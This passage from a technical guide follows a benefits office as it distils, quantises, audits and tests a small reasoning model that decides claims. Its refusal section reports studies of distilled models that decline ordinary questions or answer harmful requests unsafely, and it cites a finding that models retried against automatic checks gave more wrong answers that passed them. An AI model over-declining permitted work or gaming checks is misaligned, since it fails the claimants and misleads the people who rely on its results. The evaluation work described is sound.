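Developers can also combine the two signals in a single stage, for example by using a verifier to decide which of the teacher's scores to apply. Zhang surveys several of these hybrids. Separate stages suit the office better, because an auditor can compare the checkpoints before and after each stage to find which one introduced a fault. The reward should cover the calculated figures as well as the decision, as the verifier for the traces does. After either stage, the office should repeat its tests of the reasoning, because this kind of training may make the student rely less on the evidence it cites.

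### What an auditor needs

After SFT, an auditor can read everything the teacher contributed. On-policy distillation makes this harder, because the student writes the attempts and the teacher influences it through the scores attached to them. If the teacher gave "qualifies" a slightly lower probability whenever a letter mentioned epilepsy, nobody would notice by reading the attempts. If the scores were stored, an auditor could compare the rewards for that word in otherwise identical claims with and without epilepsy.

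For every attempt, the office should keep:

- the claim, the full text of the attempt and the settings used to sample it
- the hash of the student checkpoint that wrote it
- the student's and the teacher's log-probability for each token, including any alternatives used in training
- the hash of the teacher's weights, the prompt format and the software that computed the scores
- the exact rule that turned scores into updates, including any cap on the size of a reward

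The last item is necessary because, as Zhang points out, methods with the same name can differ in most of these choices.

Lu names Qwen3-32B as the teacher in the main text of his study, but explains in a footnote that he used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Wu and colleagues later described the experiment as using Qwen3-32B. An auditor who recomputed the scores with Qwen3-32B would get different numbers and might suspect tampering. By June 2026, Thinking Machines had also withdrawn the student, the base version of Qwen3-8B, from the training service Lu used, so anyone repeating the experiment would need their own copy of that model.

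Scoring in advance makes the auditor's work much easier. In standard on-policy distillation, the student changes after every step, so over 150 steps, 150 slightly different versions generate the attempts. To check which version generated each attempt, the auditor would need all 150 checkpoints, about 2.4 TB at 16 GB each. With stored scores, one checkpoint generates every attempt and one teacher scores them before training begins. The office can put the results in one file and record its hash. For 17,000 attempts of 8,000 tokens each, the text and one score per token from each model take up about 1.6 GB.

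The auditor can then run the stored teacher over the same attempts and compare the scores, allowing for small rounding differences. Rescoring the whole set would take about four GPU-hours and cost $8 at the speed Wu and colleagues report. A match would confirm that this teacher produced these scores, but she would have to re-run the training to confirm that the office trained on them.

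## Preparing the file that runs on the local machine

Training ends with a checkpoint that uses two bytes for each parameter. The office has to convert it into a file for the runtime, the program that loads a model and generates text. In the example, the runtime is llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, which reads the GGUF file format. The conversion usually compresses the parameters too, and it can change some of the model's decisions.

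### Storing parameters with fewer bits

Quantisation replaces each parameter w with a small whole number q, and stores one scale s for a whole group of parameters. A simple version with b bits works like this:

s = max|w| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

q = w/s, rounded to the nearest whole number

Suppose a group contains the parameters 0.70, −0.32, 0.04 and 0.11. With 4 bits, q can run from −7 to 7, so s is 0.70/7 = 0.1. The file stores 7, −3, 0 and 1, and the runtime multiplies them by 0.1 to get approximate parameters back.

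| Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.32 | −0.320 | −0.30 | −0.23 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.110 | 0.10 | 0 |

Each bit removed roughly doubles the typical rounding error. A single large parameter also increases the error for its whole group. If the first number were 7.0, the 4-bit scale would be 1 and the other three numbers would all round to 0. llama.cpp's basic formats limit this error by giving each group of 32 parameters its own scale (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*).

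### Memory and speed

The scales also take up space. With one 16-bit scale for every 32 parameters, an "8-bit" file uses 8.5 bits per parameter. The popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M keeps some parameters at 6 bits, and *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) lists three models in this format at 4.87 to 5.15 bits per parameter.

The card also has to hold the attention cache. For every token so far, each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look back at it. Meta's published configuration for Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes

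2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

A claim with its rules averages 4,000 tokens and a trace averages 8,000, so the cache typically takes 1.6 GB. At the 32,768-token limit used in training, it takes 4.3 GB.

| Format | Weights | Weights and typical cache | Weights and largest cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16.0 GB | 17.6 GB | 20.3 GB |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 8.5 GB | 10.1 GB | 12.8 GB |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | about 5 GB | 6.6 GB | 9.3 GB |

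Cache size varies a lot between models with similar parameter counts. Olmo 3 7B has 32 key-value heads, but three quarters of its layers attend to only the last 4,096 tokens, so its cache is typically about 3.2 GB.

All three formats fit on the office's 24 GB card, with a little memory left for the runtime, so the main reason to compress the model is speed. The card has to read all the weights to generate each token. If it reads 1,000 GB a second, about the rate of a fast consumer card, an 8,000-token trace takes at least 128 seconds at 16 bits, 68 seconds at 8 bits and 40 seconds at 4 bits.

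### Effects on accuracy and trace length

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of compressing four of DeepSeek's distilled students and the larger model QwQ-32B. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five tests of mathematics, programming and science, followed by the average number of tokens per answer. The 4-bit and 3-bit columns use AWQ, a method that protects the parameters that most influence the output. The 8-bit column is a harsher test than an ordinary 8-bit file, because the cache and the intermediate results were also compressed.

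| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 48.5 / 11,248 | 49.1 / 11,497 | 46.3 / 13,062 | 29.0 / 28,048 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 63.5 / 8,988 | 61.7 / 8,915 | 62.2 / 9,344 | 57.3 / 11,015 |
| Llama student, 8B | 61.3 / 9,551 | 60.4 / 9,480 | 58.1 / 9,958 | 46.8 / 10,068 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 70.7 / 8,502 | 71.9 / 8,172 | 70.4 / 8,358 | 66.7 / 9,733 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0 / 9,947 | not reported | 78.1 / 10,407 | 72.9 / 10,546 |

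Some compressed models scored higher than the originals, so differences of a point or two probably mean little. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the same models a year earlier in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* and got similar results. In both studies, the 8-billion-parameter Llama student lost less than a point at 8 bits, 1 to 3 points at 4 bits and at least 11 points at 3 bits.

Accuracy falls more on hard problems than it does on average. On AIME problems, AWQ at 4 bits lowered the Llama student's score from 44.4% to 30.0% in tests by Lotfi and colleagues, and from 34.2% to 28.3% in tests by Liu and colleagues. GPTQ, another 4-bit method, lowered it by 3 points in the first set of tests and not at all in the second. A benefits model might likewise remain as accurate on simple claims but become less accurate on claims that involve several exceptions.

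The number of bits alone doesn't identify a format. Kurt compressed a Llama 3.1 8B chat model with three of llama.cpp's 3-bit formats, and the compressed models scored between 68.3% and 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 77.6% at 16 bits. Methods such as GPTQ also depend on calibration data, a sample of text that guides how the software rounds the model's weights. Liu and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter student compressed to 3 bits averaged 28.3% when they calibrated GPTQ on Wikipedia text and 38.1% when they used reasoning traces. An auditor would therefore also want a copy of the calibration data, unless the format needs none, as with llama.cpp's basic 8-bit format.

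The traces are longer mostly because the model fails to stop. On 500 competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter student made 72 errors at 16 bits and 265 at 3 bits. In 139 of the 265, it reached the right answer somewhere in its trace but did not give it as the final answer. When asked for the largest eight-digit binary number, for example, the 16-bit model answered 255 after about 1,100 tokens. The 3-bit model also calculated 255, but then repeatedly questioned the wording and never finished.

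To find the cause, Lotfi and colleagues ran both versions over the same text and compared their probabilities for each next token. The versions agreed most closely on digits and mathematical symbols, and differed most where the original model was already uncertain, which is also where words such as "wait" and "but" are likely. After compression, the benefits model may therefore still calculate 15.6 correctly but become more likely to reconsider the question instead of deciding.

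A sampling setting can partly correct this. Lotfi and colleagues lowered the scores of 50 such words before the software picked each token. In the 1.5-billion-parameter student, this shortened traces by 12% to 23% on average and kept or slightly improved accuracy. The office should test the setting before using it, because the same words often introduce a useful recheck or a search for exceptions.

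The cache can also be compressed, but the results are less predictable. Liu and colleagues used one 4-bit method on the caches of two similar models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student's average score hardly changed, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's fell from 63.3% to 6.3%, because a few extremely large values in its cache stretched the 4-bit scales and left the other values imprecise. Some newer models replace most of the cache with a running summary of fixed size. *STEPQuant* (2026) reports that storing this summary with a crude 4-bit method made a Kimi model write over 63,000 tokens per AIME problem and get almost none right. The office has enough memory to keep the cache at 16 bits and should do so.

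The office chooses the 8-bit format for the weights. If it handles 50,000 claims a year and takes a majority vote over five attempts at each, it needs about 685 traces a day. The 16-bit model could generate at most 675 a day, and the 8-bit model about 1,270. An office with fewer claims could skip quantisation.

### Equal accuracy with different decisions

Two files can have the same accuracy and still disagree about individual claims. *HiFA4* (2026) defines a flip rate for measuring this:

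flip rate = number of inputs on which the two versions give different answers / number of inputs

It also separately counts the answers that were right before compression and wrong afterwards. If compression corrects 12 wrong decisions and introduces 12 new errors, accuracy is unchanged, but 12 people now get a wrong decision instead of a correct one.

*Chinese Decision* (2026) tested three small models, of 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, that choose an answer without writing a trace. Across 307,900 decisions, llama.cpp's 8-bit format changed accuracy by at most 0.018 percentage points, but it changed about 1% of the answers. In each model, roughly 1,000 answers went from right to wrong and a similar number went from wrong to right. If the office's model behaved the same way, about 500 of its 50,000 claimants would get a different decision.

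Other kinds of conversion have similar effects. In the same study, merging a LoRA adapter into the base model's 16-bit weights changed about half a percent of answers. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) put one image-recognition model through different conversion tools, and one of the resulting 8-bit versions corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones. Conversion probably most affects claims on which the model's confidence was already low. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes earlier work in which 4-bit compression disproportionately harmed performance on such questions.

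When a model writes traces, random sampling can change its decisions between runs of the same file. For a fairer comparison, the office should first run the 16-bit model twice with different seeds and count the decisions that differ. If 2% differ, a 2.1% difference between the 16-bit and 8-bit models is little cause for concern.

An audit should treat the quantised file as a different model from the training checkpoint. The office should run all its tests on the exact file it will use, and repeat them if it changes the format or the conversion tool. Results from the checkpoint still help show whether a fault arose in training or conversion.

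### Everything else that affects an answer

The same weights can give different answers if the software around them changes. The office therefore writes a list, often called a manifest, that identifies every part of the system. The entries below are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Part | How a change could affect a decision | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Compression changes some decisions | GGUF file, Q8_0, hash 3fa9…c210; source checkpoint 91be…07d4; name and version of the converter |
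| Tokeniser | It might split "15.6" in a way the model rarely saw in training | Hash 77d0…1e3b |
| Chat template, the text and markers placed around each claim | Empty reasoning markers can stop the model writing a trace | Hash c04f…88a2 |
| System prompt, the standing instructions before each claim | Dropping "check every exception" could shorten the search | Hash 5b16…f9e7 |
| Benefit rules | An old version may contain an old limit on hours | Version in force from 1 March; hash e220…6c4d |
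| Sampling settings | Temperature 0 makes endless loops more likely | Temperature 0.6; top-p 0.95; limits on tokens; rule for choosing seeds |
| Runtime | A new version may calculate in a different order | Exact build of llama.cpp and its start-up options; hash of the program a81c…3305 |
| Program that reads the decision | It may misread an unusual phrase | Version 1.4; hash 0d9e…b716 |
| Hardware | Another card may round differently | Model of graphics card; driver version |

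A GGUF file can contain the tokeniser and chat template along with the weights, in which case one hash covers all three. But the runtime can override the template when it starts, so the manifest also has to include the start-up options. The office can't hash hardware, so it can only record which hardware it uses.

The office computes each hash with a standard function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters. It then hashes the manifest, so one short string identifies the whole system. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) similarly uses hashes of hashes to identify the checkpoints of a training run.

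Hashes alone don't protect against tampering, because someone who can replace the model may also be able to replace the manifest. The office therefore signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that it keeps away from the machine that decides claims. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key approved this exact manifest. When the machine starts, a script loads the model only if the signature is valid and the recomputed hashes match the manifest.

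Someone with full control of the machine could disable that script, so an auditor should keep her own copy of the signed manifest and occasionally use her own software to check the files' hashes against it. The signature identifies who approved the files but isn't evidence that the model works well.

### Why the same claim can get different answers

Even with every file fixed, the model may not write the same text twice, because computers round as they add. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show this with three 16-bit numbers:

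(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

Near 65,504, this format can represent only every 32nd whole number. In the second line, −65,503 rounds to −65,504, so the 1 is lost. The order also differs between graphics cards. In another example by Badash and colleagues, multiplying the same two short lists of numbers gave 0 on one NVIDIA card and 0.0020 on another.

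Small rounding differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. Suppose that after calculating 15.6, the student gives "so" a probability of 0.4001 and "wait" 0.3999. A rounding difference can reverse their order, so that at temperature 0 the software picks "wait" instead, and everything after it may change. Fixing the seed at temperature 0.6 doesn't prevent this, because the same random number can fall just on one side of the boundary between two tokens on one machine and just on the other side on another.

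*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a 2025 study that ran models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 9%, and output lengths varied by up to 9,000 tokens. For reasoning models, nearly every answer diverged within about the first 100 tokens.

Batch size is the number of requests the software processes together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies it as the main reason online services give varying answers at temperature 0. With many requests, each part of the card can work through a complete sum. With only one request, the software may split the sum into pieces to use the whole card, and then add the pieces. This changes the order of addition, so one claimant's answer could depend on how many other claims the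 machine was processing.

### Getting the same answer again

One solution is to use software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab published routines that do this, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers added them to SGLang, a program for serving many users at once. The routines make matrix multiplication about 20% slower, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. The slowdown can be larger for a whole task. A second-hand summary on OpenAI's forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that the time rose from 26 to 42 seconds in one test.

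It is simpler for the office to process one claim at a time. The batch size is then always one, so the same request on the same software and card should give the same text. The office would finish far fewer traces a day than with batches, but the 8-bit model is fast enough. The office should also stop the runtime from reusing calculations from earlier claims with the same rules, because this can change how it groups the additions. To check the setup, the office can run the same 100 claims on two different days and compare the outputs token by token.

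This doesn't make results match on a different type of card. Doing more of the arithmetic in 32-bit numbers makes differences smaller and rarer, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) warns that it doesn't guarantee a match. Badash and colleagues worked out the exact order of operations and rounding that three generations of NVIDIA cards use for matrix multiplication, and reproduced the results bit for bit on an ordinary processor. Their method could eventually let an auditor check old decisions without the original card, but it is slow and covers only matrix multiplication, so the auditor would still have to reproduce the model's other calculations. For now, the office should keep a spare card of the same type.

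### The decision log

A claimant may appeal months after a refusal, when the office has already updated the model. To reproduce the original decision, the office needs a log entry with:

- the claim number, the time and the hash of the signed manifest then in force
- the exact tokens the model received, including the claim, the rules and everything the template added
- the seed, the batch size and the identity of the graphics card
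- every token the model wrote, with its log-probability
- whether the model finished or reached its token limit
- the decision that the program read from the text, and any change a member of staff made

If the office votes over five attempts, it should log all five. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether it reran a claim until it got the result it wanted. At four bytes for each token and each log-probability, the log of a claim with five attempts takes about 340 KB, so 50,000 claims a year take 17 GB. The office also has to keep every model file and runtime that the log refers to, for as long as claimants can appeal.

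To check a decision, the auditor verifies the signature and hashes, loads the old files on the same type of card, and runs the logged input with the logged seed. *DiFR* (2025) explains that a single re-run is enough to check for an exact match when the model, software and hardware are all fixed.

If the original type of card is no longer available, her model may write a different text even though the log is genuine. She can then have the model score each token of the logged text, as the teacher scored the student's attempts in training. Rounding should cause small differences between the logged and computed log-probabilities throughout. If the two values for "refused" are far apart, either the text or the model has probably changed.

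Each log entry can include the hash of the previous one to make later changes visible. Altering or deleting an old entry breaks the chain, unless someone recomputes every later hash. If the office sends the latest hash to the auditor each week, she can detect this recomputation too. The hashes reveal almost nothing about the claimants, but the log contains their medical and financial details, so the office has to protect it at least as carefully as the original letters.

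## Measuring what the student can and cannot do

The office can now test the exact file it plans to use. It also runs the teacher and the untouched base model on the same claims, to measure how much its training improved on the base model and how far the student still falls short of the teacher.

### Comparing the three models fairly

All three models need the same claims, rules and instructions, but each should get them in the layout used in its training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that chat models scored lower without their usual template. The office's base model has no such template, so its prompt should include a few worked claims to show the form of an answer.

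The models also need the same token budget, and it has to be generous because a tight one can reverse their ranking. With up to 32,768 tokens per answer, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student solved 94.1% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 77.1%. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) stopped both models' reasoning after 600 tokens and used at most eight steps of it. With these limits, the student scored 23.4% and the chat model 50.5%.

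Even a limit of thousands of tokens can be too small. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, asked ten small models 1,000 questions about company filings. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 74.6% when it reasoned first, but it hit the 8,192-token limit on 180 questions. On the answerable questions it finished, it scored 85.1%, compared with 84.4% on the same questions without reasoning. The office should therefore report unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

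### What repeated sampling fixes

Suppose a model solves 21 of the 30 problems on an AIME exam, or 70%. If the problems are a random sample of their kind, the standard error, the typical distance between this score and the model's true success rate, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/30) ≈ 0.084

or about 8 points. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 53% to 87%.

Part of this error comes from the answers the model happened to write, and part from the problems that happened to be on the exam. Suppose the model always solves 15 of the problems, never solves 3, and solves each of the other 12 half the time. With k runs,

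SE² = (B + W/k)/n

where W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the problems, here 0.10, and B is the variance of the success rates pᵢ between problems, here 0.11.

| Runs | Error for these 30 problems | Error for problems of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 points | 8.4 points |
| 10 | 1.8 points | 6.3 points |
| 64 | 0.7 points | 6.1 points |

Repeated runs give a precise score on this exam, but they don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 problems. The invented figure of 5.8 points is realistic. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student ten times, and its scores had a standard deviation of 6.3 points. They recommend at least ten runs for exams this small, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs can disagree. Some published gains disappear when models are tested repeatedly. The developers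 of OpenRS, a set of 1.5-billion-parameter models, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement.

For the office, more claims are worth more than more runs. At 95% accuracy on 1,000 claims, the standard error is only 0.7 points.

Comparing models claim by claim can also reveal a difference that their overall scores don't. Suppose the student gets 92.0% of 1,000 claims right and the teacher 90.4%. Treated as separate samples, these scores are too close to show which model is better. But suppose the models differ on only 40 claims, with the student right on 28 and the teacher on 12. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which Nandula used to compare models.

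None of this accounts for chance variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the random training seed shifted a 35-billion-parameter model's results more than any change to its data or recipe. Detecting a 6.3-point improvement would take about 11 training runs of each version. The model's design may have increased the variation, but an office that trains one student with each of two recipes still can't tell which recipe is better, even if it can tell which student is.

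### Small reasoning models in late 2026

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives Google's own scores, in percent, for four models in one family. The two smallest have 5 and 8 billion parameters in total, of which Google counts 2.3 and 4.5 billion as effective.

| Test | Task | 2.3B | 4.5B | 12B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 37.5 | 42.5 | 77.5 | 89.2 |
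| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 44.0 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| IFBench | Precise instructions | 38.0 | 44.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | 43.4 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| Big Bench Extra Hard | Varied reasoning puzzles | 21.9 | 33.1 | 53.0 | 74.4 |
| Tau2, telecom | Customer service with tools | 19.7 | 18.4 | 54.4 | 69.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Long tasks at a command line | 3.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
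| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | – | – | 5.2 | 19.5 |

The 12-billion-parameter model is close to the 31-billion one on the first four tests and far behind on the last two. Larger models are further ahead. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Inkling Small, which has 276 billion parameters, scored 89% on GPQA Diamond and 32% on Humanity's Last Exam.

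Other developers make stronger claims for small models. Sina, the Chinese company behind Weibo, reports that its VibeThinker-3B matches models more than 200 times its size on AIME 2026, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*. Zyphra (2026) describes its ZAYA1-8B as competitive with a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1.

Accuracy varies widely in independent tests. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the 4.5-billion Gemma averaged 75.8% using 15 GB of memory, and a 26-billion Gemma averaged 77.6% using 48 GB. Nandula's test is closer to the office's work because models had to find a figure in supplied pages and quote the passage containing it. Without separate reasoning, accuracy ranged from 82.7% for Qwen3.5-9B to 17.1% for Olmo 3 7B.

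The Olmo result should worry the office, which chose a model from the same family. Nandula tested Ai2's chat version, and about three quarters of its responses to answerable questions either failed an automatic check or declined to give a figure, so the main problem may have been the required answer format. The office trains its student to use the office's own format, but it should still compare the student with one trained on another base, such as Qwen3 8B.

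The office should also try a somewhat larger model without training it further. Willison (2026) notes that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, one point behind open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. At about 5 bits per parameter, it would fit on the office's card and run at roughly half the student's speed. If it decided claims better than the student, the office would have to weigh that against Olmo's published training data.

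### Which skills transfer

Mathematics transfers well. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested OpenThinker-7B, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT on traces from DeepSeek-R1. This training raised its score from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. For code, Sina entered VibeThinker-3B in programming contests held after its training ended, and it solved 123 of 128 problems on the first attempt. VibeThinker-3B's training combined SFT with reinforcement learning, so distillation accounts for only part of this result.

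Gains shrink on less familiar problems. On Minerva, a collection of university-level science and mathematics questions, OpenThinker-7B scored only 3 points higher than the model it started from, which is within the variation between runs. Guha and colleagues found a starker example in the distilled model that solved one version of a puzzle but failed another.

Factual knowledge often gets worse after distillation. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student with its base model. Accuracy fell from 63.2% to 47.2% on TriviaQA, which contains general-knowledge questions, and from 7.2% to 3.9% on the harder SimpleQA. Factual knowledge also depends on model size. On the factual questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), NVIDIA's 9-billion-parameter Nemotron scored 34%, its 30-billion model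 45% and its 120-billion model 61%.

Long tasks and tool use also remain difficult. After distillation, Kopiczko and colleagues' Qwen3-4B student still failed more than half of its tasks in simulated apps. The weakness isn't uniform, though. On Tau2's airline tasks, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model matched the 31-billion-parameter one at 75%.

The benefits model needs no tools and gets the rules in its prompt, so it relies mostly on skills that transfer. It may be weakest at reading claimants' letters, where the facts are in running text. The ten models in Nandula's study averaged 79% on figures from the current period in companies' main financial tables but only 41% on figures in running text.

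### Refusals of harmful requests

Here we say a model "declines" when it won't answer, because "refuses" could be confused with refusing a benefit. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with chat models of the same family.

| Measure, in percent | Chat models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to requests designed to elicit harm | 80 | 20 |
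| Declined ordinary moral questions | 0.5 | 32.0 |
| Stereotyped answers to neutral prompts | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| Declined questions about events after training | 24.5 | 8.2 |
| Leaked personal data despite examples of protecting it | 22.4 | 5.1 |

The distilled models got worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but better at protecting personal data. The comparison doesn't prove that distillation removed good behaviour, because one student started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but was compared with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. That student may never have learned to decline harmful requests. The office's student also starts from a base version and has the same gap.

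Developers have tried several remedies, many of which reduce reasoning ability somewhat. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training on short, standard refusals restores the behaviour but can weaken reasoning considerably. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that copying another model's refusals made students less safe and worse at GSM8K. Removing borderline cases from the data largely repaired the safety loss but not the loss in mathematics. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the problem to reasoning traces that waver over whether to help. Safety classifiers detect this wavering poorly, so the study examines ways to reduce it during distillation.

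In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model is told that a request is harmful and writes its own refusal trace, and a second model filters the traces. Training on these traces kept the model's reasoning intact, while training on data from a different model family lowered reasoning scores in every pairing tested. But testing only obviously harmful requests can overstate a model's safety. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. Both handled every direct request safely, but when they had to piece the harmful aim together from fragments, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe.

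The benefits model receives only claims, so excessive caution is probably the bigger danger. A letter may mention violence, drugs or a suicide attempt, so the test should include such letters to check that the model still decides the claim.

### Factual errors and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and used the share of answers that agreed with the most common one as the model's confidence. They then grouped the questions by confidence and calculated

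ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of questions in group b and N the total. If nine out of ten answers agree on each of 100 questions but only 70 of the majority answers are right, that group's gap is 0.2.

This error rose from about 0.11 in the base model to 0.183 in Qwen3-14B, which was trained by SFT alone. It rose only from 0.112 to 0.127 for DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student, and it fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-Z1-32B, which also had reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues didn't train these models themselves, so differences in data could explain the pattern. They also claim that SFT erases information about uncertainty inside the model, but nine of the ten values in their table supporting this are identical to the TriviaQA accuracies, so the claim needs checking.

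Longer reasoning doesn't reliably fix factual errors. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that when DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student made fewer errors after longer reasoning, 89% of the improvement came from not answering. Declining to guess is still useful for the office, because the right response to a letter with a missing payslip is to ask for the payslip. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes reinforcement learning that also rewards factual accuracy.

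### Contamination

A test score means little if the model saw the questions in training. Because Ai2 publishes Olmo's training text, an auditor can search it for each test question, first for shared runs of tokens and then for close variants. The auditor can also compare the model's accuracy on questions with and without a match. The search misses thorough paraphrases and translations, and higher accuracy on the matched questions may only mean that they are easier.

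Without the training data, she has only indirect evidence. Google states that it filtered test questions out of Gemma 4's training data, but outsiders can't check this. New questions, like those in Sina's programming contests, rule out memory of the exact problems but not of similar ones. Comparisons between old and new exams are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 20.7% on AIME 2024 but 8.7% on AIME 2025, perhaps because the second exam was harder. Oat-Zero-7B, the same model after reinforcement learning, fell from 28.0% to 8.8%. The larger fall suggests that some of the gain from reinforcement learning was specific to the 2024 exam.

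The office's invented claims can't have appeared in Olmo's pretraining data, but the benefit rules are public, and old versions of them probably did. The office can test whether the model relies on remembered rules by changing the limit in the supplied rules from 16 hours to 15. A claimant who averaged 15.6 hours should then no longer qualify. If the model still approves the claim, it may be using a limit from its pretraining data.

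### The test for the benefits model

The office assembles 2,000 claims. In 1,000 the claimant qualifies, in 800 the claimant doesn't, and in 200 the letter omits a necessary fact. Half of the claims are real letters, which stay in the building, and half are invented from the combinations of circumstances that the office reserved before training. None come from the claims it used to choose the teacher or the checkpoint. Because past decisions may be wrong, two experienced staff members decide each claim independently, and a third settles disagreements.

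The office also has to check the test itself for faulty questions. In samples of 100 questions, Nandula's first three versions had 13, 24 and 4 faulty ones, and only the fourth met the target of 98 good ones. An AI assistant did that review, but the office should assign it to staff. Someone outside the training team then records the hash of the finished set and keeps it.

Before seeing any results, the office and the auditor agree to require 95% confidence that the model, acting alone, wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of claimants who qualify. With 1,000 such claimants, that allows at most four wrongful refusals. The test is strict, since a model with a true rate of 0.5% would fail it more than half the time. They also agree that the model can refer at most 20% of claims to staff, because a model that referred every claim would never wrongly refuse anyone.

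The model decides each claim five times. These results are invented:

| | All five agree | Four agree | Closer votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,640 | 220 | 140 |
| Wrongful refusals | 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Wrongful approvals | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| Decisions despite a missing fact | 1 | 3 | 8 |

Overall, 81 decisions are wrong, or about 4%. If the office refers every split vote to a person, staff handle 18% of claims and the model makes 10 errors in the remaining 1,640, so it just passes. In a year with 50,000 similar claims, about 250 people would still get a wrong automatic decision, because voting doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. While the model is new, the office should have a person confirm every refusal.

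The experimental evidence for using disagreement in this way is encouraging but limited. In an exploratory comparison by Cochran, the spread of five answers sampled at the end of the reasoning separated right answers from wrong ones better than a more elaborate signal did, for all four models and both tests. Cochran judged correctness by the majority of the same five answers, which may have inflated the result. Besides unfinished traces, the office should refer claims that need judgement and unusually long traces. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that long traces were more often wrong.

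A claim shouldn't be rerun repeatedly just to get an output that passes an automatic check. When Nandula told models which check they had failed and let them try again, accuracy rose by up to 3.9 points, but four of the ten models gave significantly more wrong answers that passed every check.

Staff record the cause of each error, such as a misread figure, the wrong weeks, a missed exception or bad arithmetic. In Nandula's test, 57% of the wrong answers that passed the checks had the wrong scale or unit, and another 30% came from the right line but the wrong column or period. The office would know from a pattern like that which claims to add to its training set.

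Small groups need extra test cases. If 60 letters mention epilepsy and the model gets them all right, its error rate for such letters could still be as high as 5%. The office therefore adds several hundred pairs of letters that differ only in whether they mention epilepsy, and counts the pairs that get different decisions.

If the model fails and the office retrains it, the next test needs new claims. Otherwise the office would gradually fit its model to the 2,000 it has already seen.

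## Testing whether the written reasoning explains the answer

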